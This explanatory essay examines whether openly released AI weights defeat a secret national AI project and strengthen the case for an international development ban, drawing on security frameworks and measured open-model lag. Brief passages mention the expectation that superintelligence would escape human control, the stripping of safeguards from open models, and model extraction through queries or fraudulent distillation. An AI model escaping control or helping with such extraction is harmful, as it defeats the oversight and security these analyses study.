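# Open-Weight AI, Secret National AI Projects and an International Ban on AI Development

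## The argument and the terms it uses

A national AI project is a single programme under state control that concentrates a country's work on the most capable AI systems and keeps its methods and results secret. Supporters usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a similar programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

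Critics reply that too much of the technology is already in public hands. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, and even sceptical observers consider it roughly as capable as the best publicly available models of early 2026. Two experts whom Gibbons quotes think the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

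Some critics go further and argue that if one state cannot keep advanced AI to itself, the only way left to control it is for all states to agree not to build it. In this dispute, a ban means an international prohibition on developing AI beyond an agreed limit. People could keep using existing systems.

### Models, weights and openness

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. During training, the model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the attempt is wrong. After enough repetitions on very large collections of data, the weights encode what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent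 experts contributed, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Running a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. The computer uses them to calculate an answer to a user's request, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. So most of what the developer paid for ends up in the file that contains the weights. Anyone who copies that file can skip the training run, though they still need hardware to run the model, and the largest models need a lot of it.

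Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. The total is only a rough guide to a model's ability, since better methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers use it, usually through an application programming interface (API), without ever seeing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its code and training data. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* draws the same distinctions and notes that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable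 Chinese ones are mostly open-weight or open-source. Politicians use the terms more loosely. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was talking about Kimi K3, an open-weight model, when he warned that "open source is not open season on American IP".

A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones, and can run open-weight models where nobody monitors their use. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, has a category for models that could, for instance, make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. The category includes such models even if their developers supply them with safeguards against that use.

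### Frontier and superintelligence

The frontier usually means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition: some definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones of the day, some also require that it could severely endanger public safety, and some are based on its size or the FLOP used to train it.

Under the comparative definition, the frontier moves, so a model on it in January may be well behind by December without having lost any of its abilities. A rule against "frontier AI" would therefore permit next year what it forbids today, and a workable ban needs a fixed threshold, set in FLOP or in tested abilities. The moving frontier also matters for measuring the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The Economist's *America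 should not imprison frontier AI* puts China's top models, most of them open-weight, only months behind the American ones.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines it as AI that would substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control, and has since drafted a treaty against it. Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general, so an official US statement about "super intelligence" may concern systems already on sale. Calls for a ban on superintelligence use the older, narrower meaning.

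### Five premises

The case against a national project and for a ban runs as follows.

1. A national project works only if it keeps a lead.
2. The lead depends on secrecy.
3. Open release and other forms of diffusion give rivals what secrecy would withhold.
4. So the project cannot control who has the technology.
5. If nobody can control the technology nationally, only a ban covering all countries can.

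Diffusion here means the spread of AI capability by any route: open release, publication, copying, theft or independent discovery.

Supporters of a national project also accept the first two premises. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says superintelligence could give an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it, and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. It discusses much deeper government involvement in security as a remedy. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, list an insufficient lead first among the ways one could fail.

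Suppose rivals match each of the project's advances after L months, and the project needs T months to turn an advance into something that lasts, such as a military advantage or a defence. Keeping a lead then has to mean keeping L larger than T, so that the project finishes before rivals catch up. Measurements of how fast open models catch up help estimate L but not T. T is harder to estimate because it depends on what a superintelligent system could do and how soon a government could use it.

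The premise about secrecy can also be challenged because a country that leads mainly by owning more computing power may keep its lead even if much of what it knows is disclosed. Barnett and Scher say that maintaining the American lead means securing AI chips, model weights and algorithmic secrets, which they define as techniques that significantly raise a model's capabilities. Chips can be smuggled, but a stock of them can't leak the way weights and techniques can.

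Diffusion can erode a secret project's advantage in two ways. Outsiders may obtain what the project has made, or they may build something comparable on their own and give it away, which makes the project's secrets less useful without exposing them. The spread of Kimi K3 may involve both. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Fable, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot took part of K3's ability from a closed model without access to its weights, then published the result. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, treats the episode as a failure to guard an API, since the alleged copying relied on fraudulent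 access to a commercial service.

Whether the step to premise 4 is valid depends on what "the technology" means. If it means AI at the level open-weight models have already reached, then no project can control who has it, because the files are on computers all over the world. If it means the project's newest AI, premise 4 does not follow from the existence of open models that trail behind, because a project might eventually lose control of each generation of AI and still be the only one with the newest.

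Premise 5 depends on an unlisted assumption that somebody ought to control the technology. Someone who thinks its spread is harmless, or good on balance, can accept that no state can stop it and still see no reason for a ban.

### Accepting one half without the other

Many people do accept it. Stout says that weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already distributed around the world. He concludes that governments should stop trying to restrict them, strengthen security at the laboratories, and let defensive uses of open models spread as widely as the threats. He is arguing against a ban on open-weight models, which is narrower than a ban on developing more advanced AI. But his reasons also count against premise 5, since he wants the spread to continue.

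The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, thinks the United States will not win the AI race and that outlawing open source is now hopeless. He wants an international research effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with AI as a global public good. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories receive antitrust protection to cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) and an industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) also argue that the United States should lead in open models.

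Others doubt that an international agreement would work even if the danger is real. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argue that traditional arms control does not suit AI, because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to states' economic and military secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military systems from civilian ones. Their response to the failure of national control is therefore well short of a ban.

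One can just as easily support a ban without believing that secrecy fails. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, wants to prohibit superintelligence because it believes no one could control such systems, including their builders. It wants the prohibition to reach other countries because a plan that leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence cannot prevent it. This argument doesn't depend on models being leaked or downloaded. Barnett and Scher are a still clearer case. They compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI. They rate the risk of misuse under a US national project as low and count limited proliferation among its advantages, but they reject such a project because they rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a lasting bad political order all as high.

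Some objections to a national project have nothing to do with diffusion or a ban. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, published the objection that secretive, centralised development would concentrate power and undermine public trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a national project may be the most secure way to build advanced AI, but argues that other states would see it as a threat and that it could be misused to undermine democracy at home.

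### The same spread threatens a ban

Anyone who cites diffusion as a reason for a ban has to explain why open releases and copying would defeat a well-funded government programme with guards and security clearances but not a treaty. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the spread of capable systems increases the number of actors who can do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder. They therefore regard measures against proliferation as useful for both a national project and a halt. They also observe that a country that had gathered its AI work into one project could stop more easily because it would have fewer developers to deal with.

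Defenders of a ban can reply that it would only need to stop people from training more capable models, not recover the weights already in circulation. Frontier training now takes thousands of advanced chips, which downloading a model's weights does not provide. A ban that held would also prevent more capable models from spreading, since nobody can copy, steal or distil a model that does not exist. This reply depends on training more capable models continuing to require that many chips. If better methods keep lowering the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, people could break the ban in more places, and open-weight models that help with AI research might speed this up.

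### Being first, denying rivals, stopping criminals

Supporters of a national project have different reasons for wanting one, and open models may defeat one purpose while leaving another intact. Barnett and Scher give such a project two main goals: advancing its own AI, and keeping powerful AI from potential adversaries, including both China and terrorists. These adversaries are better treated separately here, because China can train its own advanced models, while a terrorist group currently has to use what others publish or fail to guard.

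Being first matters most to those who believe that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage over everyone else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes this as the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles, and disputes it. Donald Trump expressed the same view in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins." On this view, the winner could keep its advantage even if a rival reached AGI some months later, provided it had used those months. But the advantage may be limited. James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

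Denying the technology to rival states is a more demanding goal, because the rival must continue to lack it. A rival that lags by a few months still obtains every capability, only later. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the government wanted the rival never to have a given capability or only to stay behind. Secrecy also does not stop a rival's own researchers from making the same discoveries.

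Keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists depends on fixed thresholds, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however far the frontier has moved since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. It adds that it is hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold novices back. Fearon regards the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups, along with mass subversion, as the main danger from AGI, ahead of war between great powers. The project could be years ahead of every competitor and still fail to prevent this spread if a company in another country published a model that crossed the threshold.

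## What a secret national project would have to protect

The best-known plan for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials who understood superintelligence would never leave it to a start-up. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called the project the only sane option. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national programme to Congress, along with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules.

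### How the project would work

The government would first need power over the companies that now do the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, identifies the Defense Production Act as a possible source of that power, though she takes no position on whether a project should happen. The law lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. By claiming most of the available computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training outside the project without nationalising any companies. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

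The project would next pool chips and staff. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, on terms like those between the Defense Department and Boeing. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Britain would join because Google DeepMind is there, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in the chip supply chain. A core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, while contractors built a trillion-dollar computing cluster in the United States.

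Aschenbrenner says the project would at first use its lead mainly to defend against superhuman hacking, engineered diseases and drones that could destroy the American nuclear deterrent. It might also spend part of the lead on delaying a training run whose safety looked doubtful. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one to two months would leave none. This is in effect a rough estimate of T, the time a project needs to turn an advance into something that lasts. He also expected openly released models to trail by a couple of years, but The Economist now puts the best Chinese ones only months behind.

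Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. They would have to use a decisive advantage without violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation, and she concedes that this may be impossible. Her design therefore includes a board with legal power to block new training runs, internal auditors, emergency pauses that technical staff can trigger, and a protected channel for dissent. These checks make secrecy harder, since everyone who inspects the project has to know something about it. Aschenbrenner accepts some loss of secrecy. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

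### Weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that the thief would also need the model's architecture, but that the weights file may reveal it. Running the model would then cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

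The size of frontier model weights makes them easier to protect. They fill terabytes, and only a few systems need to read them, so a laboratory can keep them on a small number of servers and limit how fast data leaves. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take more than six years.

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each one should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
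|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
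| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At SL2 the weights are kept on servers and never on laptops. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4 the organisation isolates the storage and uses hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data. RAND describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in question. Sella Nevo, the lead author, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary such as China, and the project that Aschenbrenner describes would certainly have such an adversary.

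No laboratory has security that can resist the most capable states. Aschenbrenner points out in *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in his series, that in 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 of its own scale, where resisting those states takes level 4. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety policies, judged that OpenAI's later plans sounded like SL2 or slightly better, and that Google DeepMind's ranged from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model could do. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, and AI Lab Watch doubted that it would do so in time.

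By 2026 the leading companies had reached roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), though this is one commentator's judgement and not the result of an audit. Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure and come close to another, but the same commentator lists several lapses at the company in two months. In March a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its restricted release. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, but they suggest that even a security-minded company is far from able to withstand an attack by a thousand professionals with a billion dollars.

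Aschenbrenner uses this gap as an argument for the project. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after a crash effort by a private company, and that only something close to a government project could bring the probability of theft below ten per cent. He proposes measures including data centres with no outside network connection, guards like those at a military base, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. A first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, meant for AI data centres, appeared in May 2026.

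Isolation is harder to maintain once people start using the AI. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ruling out extraction of its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. A project could restrict queries to secure sites, but then it couldn't use its AI in ordinary hospitals, banks or power companies, including those it wants to defend against cyberattack.

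### Methods

In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Others improve a model after its main training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or make a finished model cheaper or better to run.

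These methods can leak in ways that terabytes of weights can't. Code and documents are stored on many laptops, and someone may be able to explain the central idea in a short conversation. An outsider could have learned the idea behind the transformer by overhearing a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack, including former employees, a glance at someone's screen, and internal AI assistants that show staff material they have no permission to see. The twenty experts in AI and security they consulted worried most about people talking, whether to a spy or carelessly at a conference. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

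The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At level 2 of RAND's security scale for methods, this is an informal need-to-know rule. Level 3 adds formal classification and bans personal devices from AI research. At level 4, staff work in soundproofed, electronically shielded rooms, must report certain relationships, and face limits on foreign travel. Level 5 forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments and may require staff to live on site. Most experts with an intelligence background considered the physical measures essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

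Losing a method harms the project more than the method's size suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that historical rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having eight times as much computing power. If the project also has three times as much computing power as its rival, its next training run is equivalent to one 24 times as large as the rival's.

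If the rival steals the project's weights, it immediately has a model as good as the project's, but it is back to a 24-fold disadvantage when it trains a successor with its own methods. If it steals the methods instead, it gets no model immediately, but its disadvantage shrinks to threefold for the next model and later ones, until the project discovers something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this distinction when they write that insights give a thief the capacity to build frontier AI, while weights let the thief use one instance of it.

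The same calculation applies if the rival learns the methods from a published paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests but cost much less to train, partly because of new methods. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek described both models in public technical reports. A secret project can classify its own discoveries, but it can't stop a foreign company from publishing the same techniques.

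A stolen method, however, is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a terrorist group would gain far more from stolen weights. The distinction between weights and methods also weakens as models become able to do AI research themselves. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights, because the thief could run many copies to find new methods, which would help build the next model.

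### Chips

Hardware is the easiest of the four assets to keep track of, because a stock of chips cannot leak. A rival has to obtain each smuggled chip separately, whereas with one stolen method it gets more out of every chip it already owns. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimates that export controls perhaps triple the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, and that keeping methods secret could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The second figure is his projection for the years up to AGI, and nobody has measured it.

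Chips also need protection against sabotage, tampering and spying. An adversary might insert a hidden flaw during manufacture, or infer details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. At the higher security levels, RAND's experts recommend that the organisation check the hardware supply chain independently and replace machines at fixed intervals. That would be a large task for a project that, in Aschenbrenner's account, would eventually use hundreds of millions of chips. The project might keep its methods secret, but a trillion-dollar cluster would be very hard to hide, so foreign governments would probably know that the project existed and where to attack it.

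### What people know

Even if every file is safe, researchers could reveal secrets from memory. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million to change sides. He still thinks the secrets can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the working details of any one breakthrough. He notes that Wall Street trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

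A government can vet people more thoroughly than a company can, but its security rules would make it harder to recruit talented researchers. Background checks can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and AI Frontiers warns that the project might be unable to clear many of those it wanted to hire. Others may refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that engineers would join a start-up if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. Nevo replied that SL5 would confine only the small groups who work directly with the full weights. His reply holds for weights, but the later RAND study, which he co-authored, finds that protecting methods requires broader restrictions on daily work, because methods are spread across people, conversations and documents, while weights can be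 kept in one place. The ban on working in more than one top compartment would be especially hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several fields.

Those restrictions slow the research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who wait for approval before running experiments or using certain tools, and who cannot export large amounts of data in case the data reveal something about the weights. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would still do better to advance at 90 per cent of its former speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and lose everything. He offers the ten per cent slowdown only as an illustration, but the amount of progress lost depends heavily on that figure. At 90 per cent speed, the project would lose between two and three months of progress over two years. If security halved its speed, it would lose a year, equal to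 the shorter of the leads he considers adequate.

### What the United States has done so far

By October 2026 the US government had taken several steps that people compare with a national project. None of them is one.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, aims to speed up science in general. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, and it leaves the AI companies separate and in private hands. The mission is the easiest program to mistake for a secret national AI project because the order compares its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project.

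In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, apparently under an export control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, treats such a directive as proof of how much control Washington can exert over any laboratory that makes its capabilities too widely available. In RUSI's view, an earlier executive order was a sign of this control, because it provided for "voluntary" government access to a model before anyone else. The export control directive comes closest of the three steps to state control because it affects who may use a private company's product, though Anthropic still built the models and employed the people who knew how to build them.

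On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The name uses the government's new, broad sense of superintelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter, but the appointment does not by itself put chips or researchers under government control. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 or 2028 could still come true, but that would require a merger of laboratories and an appropriation by Congress on a scale that none of these measures approaches.

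### Looser models

Some people who want a large public effort think it should not be organised around secrecy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose modelling it on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, which would be $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to build one weapon, whereas Apollo was a public, civilian programme whose technologies also found military uses. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the Defense Department, think AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology, and that the country that applies it most widely will therefore gain more than the one that invents it first.

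Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt the technology, expand the electricity supply, and fund research that companies neglect. It would also pay for security, because they expect models that cost up to $100 billion to train to become national assets that need protection from theft. The programme could therefore keep weights secret, but it would not try to keep knowledge secret, which they expect would fail and hold back American progress. They also doubt that the United States would out-build China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

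Chessen and Martell support their view of knowledge by pointing to how fast AI spread after the transformer appeared in 2017. But the leading laboratories published their advances for most of that period, and Aschenbrenner expected the gap between laboratories to grow much wider once they stopped. Chessen and Martell also reject the idea that AGI is a wonder weapon whose mere existence would decide everything. If they are right, a country can safely share much of what it knows. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months could decide a war will find an open programme reckless, even if it helps many small businesses.

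## How fast open models catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models is one of the few quantities in this dispute that researchers can measure. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to about eight months. Some of that range reflects disagreement about how good the open models are, but much of it arises because researchers test different abilities and count the months differently.

### How capability spreads

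A developer releases a model's weights by uploading the files to a public site such as Hugging Face, where other people can download them to their own machines. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It needed nothing from Z.ai to do this. Developers sometimes delay a release. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of extra safety work because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

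Methods can spread through publications. Moonshot released a technical report and some of its core infrastructure technology along with the weights of Kimi K3, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Another laboratory can test the reported methods in small experiments and use the ones that work in its next training run, though this takes time and a lot of chips. Even a short remark can be useful. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," Z.ai wrote, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the refinement of a model after its initial training, so competitors learned that they could improve a model substantially without building a new base model.

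To distil a closed model, a developer opens accounts with the company that sells it, sends the model a very large number of questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs a fairly capable model to start with, and what that model learns depends on which questions the developer asks and which ones the closed model answers.

A thief can take a model's weights or the methods used to build it. Thieves have a reason to keep quiet, since a public release would invite people to look for evidence of the theft. Theft is therefore more likely to help a rival state than to produce a new open-weight model. Researchers who change jobs remember what worked and, often more usefully, which expensive experiments failed.

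Independent discovery requires no contact with the leader. Laboratories start from the same published research and run into similar problems, so several may find the same solution. News that a competitor has succeeded also helps, because it shows that the goal is reachable. Because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, even a laboratory that learns nothing from the leader can later reach the leader's present level.

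Theft, job changes and independent discovery would continue even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow. Distillation would also continue for as long as companies sold access to their best models, and methods would keep spreading through papers unless laboratories stopped publishing those too. A Chinese laboratory with its own chips would therefore keep most of its ways of catching up, but a small criminal group would have only the weights already in circulation, whatever help it could get from closed models, and anything it could steal.

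### Measuring the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

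The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). K2.6 could still count as having matched Gemini 3 Pro under the 5 per cent rule. If the researchers had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. A separate calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

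*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64.

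K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December the model was 93 days behind. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is smallest on release day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a ban on Chinese models alone would have roughly doubled the lag for anyone who obeyed it.

Government testers have focused on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

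AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

AISI concluded that these open models lagged by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. It warned against inferring anything from this about other abilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The gap does not seem to have kept shrinking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best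 closed models had six to seven months earlier, though it used Epoch AI's cyber index, not AISI's tasks.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. Across all the subjects CAISI tested, including software engineering, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro had done worse in CAISI's tests that spring, trailing the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

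The lag may now be growing, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests it could reach nine months. The US government had just tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The older K3 had scored 57.1 on the July version, but Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so scores from different versions can't be compared to find a trend.

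### Kimi K3

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching the model. K3 handles text, images and video, and has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. NVIDIA notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the training data, so K3 is open-weight but not strictly open-source. Its licence is also more restrictive than its predecessor K2's. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, adds that the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights is growing across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons.

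*Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot claimed at launch that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model on wide release. In independent testing, K3 scored 57.1, which put it fourth in the world, and Yicai Global reported that it was slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 ranked first on WebDev Arena, which compares models by the websites they build, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which RedMonk considers closer to practical work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6 but was also more likely to make answers up.

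Counting Raschka's 95 days back from 27 July gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six months.

K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs website code inside Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average.

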